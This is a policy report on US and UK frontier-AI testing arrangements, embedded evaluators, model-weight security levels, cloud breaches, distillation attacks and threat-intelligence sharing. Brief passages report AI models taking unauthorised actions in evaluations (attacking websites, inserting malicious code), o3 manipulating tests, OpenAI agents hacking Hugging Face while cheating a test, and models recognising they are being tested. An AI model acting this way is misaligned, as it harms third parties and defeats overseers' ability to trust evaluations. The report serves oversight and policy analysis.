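CAISI had been testing models for almost two years before Trump signed the order, and its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access both before and after release. Access after release lets testers check that the model on sale behaves like the one they examined, and try attacks that users have discovered since. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

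UK AISI is known for testing major models before their public release. Its budget is about £66 million a year, according to *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site reporter.gr. It publishes some of its findings. In August 2026 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code.

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and three private testing groups, and that outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Early versions give testers more time, but testers who see only those may miss abilities that the model gains from later training. The final candidates are closer to what the public will use.

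These arrangements also cover more subjects than the order's. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outside groups examined in GPT-5, including hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. Under the order, only hacking would affect whether GPT-5 was a covered model.

| | Order 14409 | CAISSI agreements | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
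| Basis | Voluntary framework, text secret | Voluntary agreement with each lab | Voluntary agreement with each lab |
| Models | Those above a classified threshold | Major new models | Leading models that developers choose to share |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Dangerous abilities and misuse |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release | Usually before public release |
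| Publication | Nobody has to publish anything | Public reports until officials stopped them in June 2026 | Some findings |

### The framework's first months

The White House met its deadline. In early August, an official said that the framework was complete and that talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the administration did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

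The framework was still secret in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the administration have to release the results or say whether a company took part. So outsiders can't tell from Altman's remark whether the NSA's director ruled Astra a covered model, or whether the review changed anything about its release. But the remark shows that at least one leading lab used the process for its most important model of the year.

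The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a lab could train its model to do badly on them and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the administration could publish the confidentiality terms, the length of each review and the names of the companies taking part without revealing any of the tests.

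### Who tests first

Altman told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes "in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important as models improved. Later in September the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico story relayed by Mint, and a British official confirmed it in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said Washington's policy for every new frontier model was to secure US systems before companies shared the model with partners.

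Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model for testing. *ΗΠΑ* (enikos.gr), another Greek report based on Politico's, reports that Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The labs had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and angering the White House.

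Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said the institute had tested Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. This does not necessarily contradict the American official's account of the policy, because US testers may have finished with Astra first.

The American argument has some merit. A model that can find flaws in widely used software puts American hospitals and power companies at risk, and every extra copy or account makes a leak more likely. But UK AISI is an ally's testing office with a long record of handling unreleased models, so the added risk is probably small. Testing in sequence also takes longer. If each government needed 30 days, a lab would wait 60 days for both sets of results instead of 30. A lab in a hurry would probably launch without the British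 results, and British officials would lose the chance to suggest changes before release.

The dispute lasted only a few weeks before the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen) notes that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the reversal rests on the newspaper's account. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The dispute showed that a request from Washington can interrupt that access.

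### Refusals and rushed tests

The simplest way a voluntary process can fail is that a developer declines to take part. A lab that declines can launch up to 30 days before a rival that participates, and customers may never know which model was tested. Publishing the names of participants would at least let banks and hospitals favor a tested model. For now, a lab that takes part accepts the delay and gets little public credit for it unless it announces its participation, as Altman did.

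A lab can also agree to testing before release but give the testers too little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test o3 in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher if its staff had worked more on drawing out the model's abilities. A model's score depends partly on the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give it, so a low score after a short test may only reflect the lack of time. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour.

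More testing time just before launch would solve only part of this. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the private evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing the final version comes too late for some of the worst dangers, because labs use their models internally long before selling them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo says that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

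Apollo gives two further reasons. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The order partly addresses the timing problem by letting developers ask about models under development, but asking early is voluntary. The classified tests also measure hacking ability rather than a company's procedures.

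### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Section 3 makes the NSA's director responsible for "such a determination". The preceding sentence mentions both setting the threshold and designating models, so the phrase could refer to either task. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as covering both, and objects that nobody outside the agency would be able to catch its errors.

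If the agency wrongly decides that a model is not covered, the lab may launch it without giving defenders time to prepare. The lab may lose up to a month of sales if the agency makes the opposite mistake, and it cannot easily contest the decision because it has not seen the standard. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the agency applied the same threshold to every model.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, as independent assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the labs. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers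 both manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

The proposal protects the assessment from the labs' influence better than from the NSA's. The centres depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the threshold badly. Even so, a second group of experts would probably catch more technical mistakes than an agency checking its own work, and the tests could stay classified.

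### A small tester close to the White House

CAISI could provide another check on the NSA, but it has only $10 million a year, which must also fund its other work. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that its tasks in 2025 included developing voluntary standards for industry and checking foreign AI systems for back doors.

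Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that month that Chris Fall would take over, and AP later reported that he resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

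In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented Order 14409. They also had it take down its announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued testing internally but lost its main way of informing the public and other researchers. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

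OpenAI lobbied for the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had an interest in this because it had worked with the centre's staff since the Biden administration and may have expected security officials to be quicker than the centre to slow a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could hold back deployment no matter who ran it.

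In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which again raised questions about the centre's independence. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They can point to earlier political direction of the centre's work. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report from early 2025 that managers had told staff to prioritise reducing ideological bias in models.

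Others think that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because independence had not brought the centre much influence. It played only a minor part in the export block on Anthropic's models. A tester with direct access to the White House might at least be able to give its view before the government acts.

The evidence so far favours the critics. Cairncross was among the officials who stopped the centre's publications, and under the move reported in October, its senior staff would answer to him and one other man. If a future test embarrassed a company that the president had just praised, the centre would have little protection. Extra money would help it test models better, but the public would benefit only if the centre could publish again.

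### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile pledged to embed private, independent evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September 2026, and Altman made it for OpenAI on 12 September. An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's and can watch training, question staff and see how a company uses its models before release. This would address Apollo's complaint about late testing, because the evaluator would be present when an internal model first misbehaved.

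METR had already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trusted METR could therefore trust that the redactions did not hide bad news.

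Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around a developer's safety claims. A company might claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. The evaluators would try to verify or disprove the claim and publish the result. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if a company ignores their findings in its decisions.

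Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreeing to fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's models.

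The next appointment looks more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator. Its criteria require evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models. Few organisations can afford to work unpaid, so embedded evaluation will spread only if someone funds it.

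In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff interviews, which are part of METR's proposed method for investigating incidents.

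On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements could satisfy the accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the accord asks for an external auditor or evaluator but sets no level of access. A company could therefore meet the accord's 31 December deadline without letting anybody watch a model in training.

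## Protecting model weights, data centres and cloud accounts

Testing a model before release gives defenders a head start only if nobody copies the weights first. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) for running a model of that kind.

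Many labs keep their weights on machines that belong to somebody else. An online post from November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, draws the obvious conclusion that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its cloud provider. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework.)

### Who guards what

Cloud providers call the usual arrangement "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software underneath its service, and the customer secures whatever it puts on them. For a lab that rents hardware to store and run a model, the split looks roughly like this:

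| Layer | Who controls it | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | The provider, which hires the guards and decides who enters | The provider; the lab hears of a break-in only if the provider reports it |
| Chips and servers | The provider buys and repairs them; the chip maker designs their security features | Usually the provider or the chip maker |
| Identity systems | The provider runs the login system; the lab decides who gets an account | The lab for a misused account, the provider for a forged login |
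| Encryption keys | The lab decides who may use them; the provider often stores them | Whoever reads the log of key use, though a stolen copy may leave no entry |
| Staff access | Each company vets and supervises its own employees | Each company, for its own employees only |
| Monitoring | The provider logs activity on its machines, the lab logs activity in its own software | The provider sees an odd transfer; the lab knows whether it was legitimate |

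Encrypting stored weights makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but it doesn't protect the model while it runs, because the chip has to work on decrypted weights. Confidential computing could provide that protection. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) still found gaps in the technology in March 2026. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host machine's processor, and the commercial designs rely on attackers having no physical access to the hardware.

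A cloud provider's own staff can physically access its hardware. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. This is good evidence that an engineer with a login would fail to read the data, but weaker evidence that a skilled team with physical access to a server and plenty of time would fail.

The November 2025 post is mostly about such a team. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, and the post argues that this must include espionage by the companies that host its weights. Anthropic's side answered that the policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process weights. The two sides disagreed about whether a cloud executive without permission to access the weights counts as one. Outsiders can't settle the technical question because they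 haven't seen the contracts or the controls.

Cloud providers' agreements with labs also give them different levels of access to model weights. While Lina Khan was at the Federal Trade Commission, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights, but that Google and Amazon had no access to Anthropic's, even though both had invested in the company.

### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

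The best-documented case of a cloud provider being the weak point involved email rather than AI. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading mailboxes in Microsoft's Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts under the Department of Homeland Security, published its report on the breach in 2024.

The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A cloud service uses such a key to sign the digital pass it issues when somebody logs in, so whoever holds the key can forge passes. A separate flaw let passes signed with the consumer key open the mailboxes of businesses and government departments. The hackers therefore needed no passwords, and the customers' own login checks could not stop them.

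The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the break-in in June, before Microsoft had noticed it, through an alert its security team had written for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a type of log that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences. Customers with cheaper licences would have had to pay Microsoft more to get the record that exposed its own failure.

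The Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic warning about old keys still in use. The company never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation, which it did not correct until March 2024, months after learning that it had no evidence for it. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

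Afterwards, Microsoft extended the logs to customers with standard licences at no extra charge and increased the default time it keeps them from 90 to 180 days. It moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically, and it tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The Board urged every cloud provider to include such logs in its basic service. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Board, so the next cloud provider to fail on this scale may not face a comparable public investigation.

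A lab that stores weights in a cloud could suffer the same kind of attack. A login with a forged pass would look like it came from one of the lab's own engineers, and the lab could spot it only by noticing strange activity on that engineer's account.

### RAND's five levels

Labs and governments now discuss weight security mostly in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker it can probably stop.

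| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, logins with a second check, an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, constant monitoring |
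| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond any attacker below the SL4 class, so a company could defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered those eight.

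The limit on outgoing data at SL4 is easy to put into numbers:

Time to copy the weights = size of the file / rate at which data can leave

Hardware can limit how fast data leaves a system, which slows the theft of a model. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives monitoring staff a fair chance of noticing. The slower rate is still enough for written answers, since a machine producing 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second. But it would be very inconvenient for a lab that produces video or moves models between data centres. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail and harm legitimate work.

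The experts RAND consulted agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND therefore calls its lists of measures benchmarks rather than a standard, and the upper two levels are best read as informed estimates.

The scale also covers only weights. A later RAND report adds five levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make new models better. These are harder to protect because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A state with enough chips could use stolen techniques to train its own model, however well the lab had guarded its weights.

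### What companies claim to meet

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4 and reserves the highest for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, but the company has not promised to meet these recommendations. Anthropic uses its own scale. In 2025 it said it had implemented its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to protect weights against most attackers but not against the most capable states.

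*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review from August 2025, explains why labs' claims about their security began to matter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Once a lab says this, its safety case depends on keeping the weights away from extremists, and the labs claimed that their security did so. That claim corresponds roughly to SL3 and gives no assurance that the weights are safe from states.

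The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading labs at about SL3. However, *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that the companies do not publish their actual levels and that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Any lab that did so would not have met RAND's benchmark for SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

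In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited launch. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the lab can close the account. But the group got in through an outside company, and RAND lists going through suppliers with access to information as one way to steal weights.

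Cloud providers make similar promises about their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies. When one of these companies hosts another lab's weights, that lab relies mainly on its contract and the provider's general security certifications.

Little independent evidence is available for any company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. SL3 therefore fairly describes what the labs claim, and probably what the better ones have, but no public audit confirms that any lab has reached it.

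### Why the top level may need the state

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what SL5 would require. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

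The draft puts all work on the protected models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights sit in even more isolated enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. The task force wants labs to have the ability, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to this level within six months of deciding to. It starts with buildings and chips because they can't be produced quickly.

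A company's limits are clearest in staff vetting. It can interview candidates and their references, but it has no access to intelligence files that might show a link to a foreign service. The draft describes its five grades of internal clearance as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government system, and leaves open whether that is enough. If it isn't, the possible remedies are classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

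Secrecy about methods is another obstacle. State attackers keep software flaws secret, sometimes for years, and a lab can't easily prepare for a technique that only intelligence agencies know about. Chips are a third problem, because their security features take years to develop and a single customer has limited influence over a manufacturer's plans. A government that also buys chips could add to the pressure. Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort on the whole problem.

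It is less clear that a lab could run an ordinary business at SL5. The draft assumes a lab close to automating its own research, where most of a model's value comes from use inside the company. Such a model can work in isolation, but one that answers millions of customers has to be connected to them, and RAND concluded that serving customers at SL5 still needed more research. Government help could also be awkward for companies that recruit worldwide, because an agency that vets a lab's staff gains influence over whom the lab employs.

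### What Section 4(c) offers

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 2026, contains the American government's main offer of such help. Under Section 4(c), the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director must form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The NSA works through its AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of support, so the agencies can choose among them.

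First, agencies can share threat intelligence with companies. The NSA might tell a lab that a particular foreign group is trying to hire its engineers, or give a cloud provider the addresses of servers that the group uses. If an agency has to end its contracts with a company that acts against the administration's policy, the memorandum allows the agency to grant a waiver for up to a year, and intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons.

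In a joint red-team exercise, government specialists attack a company's defences with its consent. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and few private firms can supply many of them. The cloud provider would also have to agree, because an exercise limited to the lab's own software would miss a flaw like the one in Exchange Online.

The government can also help vet personnel, which addresses the task force's main doubt about private security. The memorandum doesn't specify whose staff would be vetted. Vetting only a lab's researchers would leave a large security gap if the technicians who repair the servers work for a cloud provider and aren't vetted to the same standard.

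Joint research is for work that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". An obvious candidate is the sealed hardware module that RAND recommended developing, which could run a model without ever releasing its weights. No lab has much reason to pay for the development by itself, since its competitors could buy the finished product too.

The support for data centres covers physical and digital security. It is the part of Section 4(c) that fits cloud providers best, because they control the fences, guards and networks, and a lab that rents space can't improve these without the provider's help.

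The last item is technical support like that given to the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The NSA already offers them free services, including scans for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. These services would do little for Amazon or Google but might greatly help a small company that makes cooling equipment or software for a data centre. That help matters because attackers often come in through suppliers.

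Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) confirms that participation is voluntary. The memorandum sets aside no money for the partnerships and makes everything subject to the funding Congress provides. It also does not protect a provider from lawsuits for acting on a government warning.

### After the October deadline

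The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. Two days earlier, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called for deeper collaboration with industry and warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to announce their partners, and the public signs of progress are indirect.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which AI specialists with security clearances help to evaluate and harden commercial models. The partnership seems to predate the memorandum, and the article interprets Section 4(c) as an attempt to extend it. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies in the government's testing programme. If the agency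 is that discreet about testing, its silence about security partnerships is little evidence for or against their existence.

Some joint work was public. In October the NSA's centre, CAISSI and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, with comments from members of a NIST consortium, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. In December the NSA urged agencies to strengthen their encryption after AI companies made discoveries that might weaken it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the move in a joint statement, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

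Both examples are written advice, and neither shows that the government has vetted a data-centre technician or attacked a lab's defences in an exercise. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted on 5 October that CISA was missing from the new White House task force. CISA helped write the October practices, but its absence from the task force is odd given its work with private infrastructure operators.

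### Checking who rents the computers

Guarding a data centre also means knowing who its customers are. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names so that their attacks seemed to come from inside the United States, then abandoning the servers before investigators reached them.

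Under the proposal Commerce published in January 2024, providers would have to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and certify their procedures to the department every year. The department could restrict accounts from particular countries or customers. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The proposal would also carry out Biden's plan for reports on foreign customers who train powerful models.

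The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office, and the proposal appears to have stalled. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but his own 2021 order remains in force and still provides a legal basis for identity checks. American cloud providers are barred from serving sanctioned customers and want to be sure they will be paid, but no general federal rule requires them to verify foreign customers' identities.

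The most common objection to identity checks is their cost. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, and today anybody with a card can rent a server in minutes. A large provider could spread the expense over millions of accounts, but a small one might struggle. Another objection is that the checks would create large stores of identity documents worth stealing, and European customers might ask whether handing data to American officials breaks their own law. A third is that customers would move to foreign providers, so American companies would lose business and American investigators would lose the records.

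These objections are strongest for small accounts. Someone who needs one server can rent it in dozens of countries, but customers who need 20,000 advanced chips can rent them in few places, already negotiate contracts with the provider's staff, and are few enough to check. A rule limited to very large rentals would cost little and be hard to evade by moving abroad, but it would not address the hackers using small servers who prompted the 2021 order. Neither the broad rule nor the limited one would catch a front company with genuine papers.

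### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect security for the weights would not stop a distillation attack, the only kind of attack that Section 4(c) names. The attacker opens accounts with a lab and sends its model many questions, chosen to draw out a valuable skill such as programming. The attacker stores the answers, with as much of the model's reasoning as the service shows, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it costs a fraction of what the attacker would spend developing the skill itself. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation is an attack when it is used on somebody else's model against the terms of use.

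In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could legitimately reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a limit on queries from one set of credentials, but an attacker with 24,000 accounts can stay under almost any limit that paying customers would accept.

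The lab therefore has to find the connections between accounts. It can look for prompts built on the same template, shared payment details, or hundreds of accounts that become active in the same minute. These checks produce false alarms, because a university testing a model also sends thousands of similar questions.

A cloud provider that resells the model can look for the same connections, but only on its own platform. According to Anthropic, the attacking networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's service and those of other cloud companies, so each company saw only part of the campaign. To see all of it, the companies would have to pool account details, which privacy promises and commercial rivalry discourage. The provider also profits from each query in the short run, while the lab bears most of the damage if the model is successfully copied.

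A provider that only rents out hardware may be hosting the attacker's training run. The run would look like any other customer training a model, and power readings and network traffic wouldn't show that the training data came from Claude. If the attacker trains the copy on its own chips in China, no American cloud provider would see the training at all. An intelligence agency might still learn which company is doing it, and its warning could help the lab find accounts that looked harmless individually.

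## Sharing intelligence on attackers and software flaws

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. An agency shares it when, for example, it tells a lab which foreign company is copying its model. Labs, cloud providers and agencies also send each other reports of flaws in ordinary software. AI models now find these flaws faster than people can fix them. A 2015 US statute protects companies in both kinds of exchange, but Congress has let it lapse twice since autumn 2025.

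### What a warning contains

Suppose a lab discovers that one hacking group controls forty of its accounts. Another lab needs enough detail to recognise the group, and a cloud provider needs enough to find the group's servers. Neither needs to read the group's conversations, which may contain data stolen from victims.

| What the lab holds | What would help another company | What the lab should take out |
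|---|---|---|
| Sign-up records | The pattern, such as forty accounts opened in one hour with similar email addresses | Details of real people, including the owners of stolen cards |
| Connection logs | Network addresses, and the hours when the group used them | Addresses that ordinary customers were also using |
| Conversations | A short description of what the group was trying to do | Prompts, answers and any victim's data in them |
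| Evidence about targets | The industry or type of organisation | The target's name, unless the recipient is the target |

Network addresses are easy to share but soon go out of date, because attackers rent servers for a few days and move on. An address may also belong to a commercial privacy service used by thousands of people, and a company that blocks it locks them all out. An attack group's working habits change more slowly, so a description of them stays useful for longer. Copycats could also use that description, which is a reason to send it to fewer people.

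Senders commonly use a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, to limit who may see a warning. Red restricts it to the named recipients, amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, green lets them share it with the wider security community, and clear lets them share it with anyone. The code is a convention and depends on recipients respecting it.

### The channels

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of agencies and companies formed in 2021. In January 2025 the collaborative issued a voluntary playbook for AI incidents, after two exercises with about 150 participants. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should report about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and explains how CISA will pass the information on.

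The playbook is still usable, but CISA has less capacity to act on what it receives. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the agency was sending out fewer alerts because of cuts to its staff and funding. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Trump had hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

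The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI threats under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, power companies and other industries have had such centres for years. The AI centre was still a plan at the start of 2026, and its present status is unclear. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 does part of the same job, but deals with software flaws rather than attackers.

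Labs can also warn each other without involving the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The three largest cloud providers are members, so a warning could in principle reach them as well as the labs. Members keep what they exchange confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often they send warnings.

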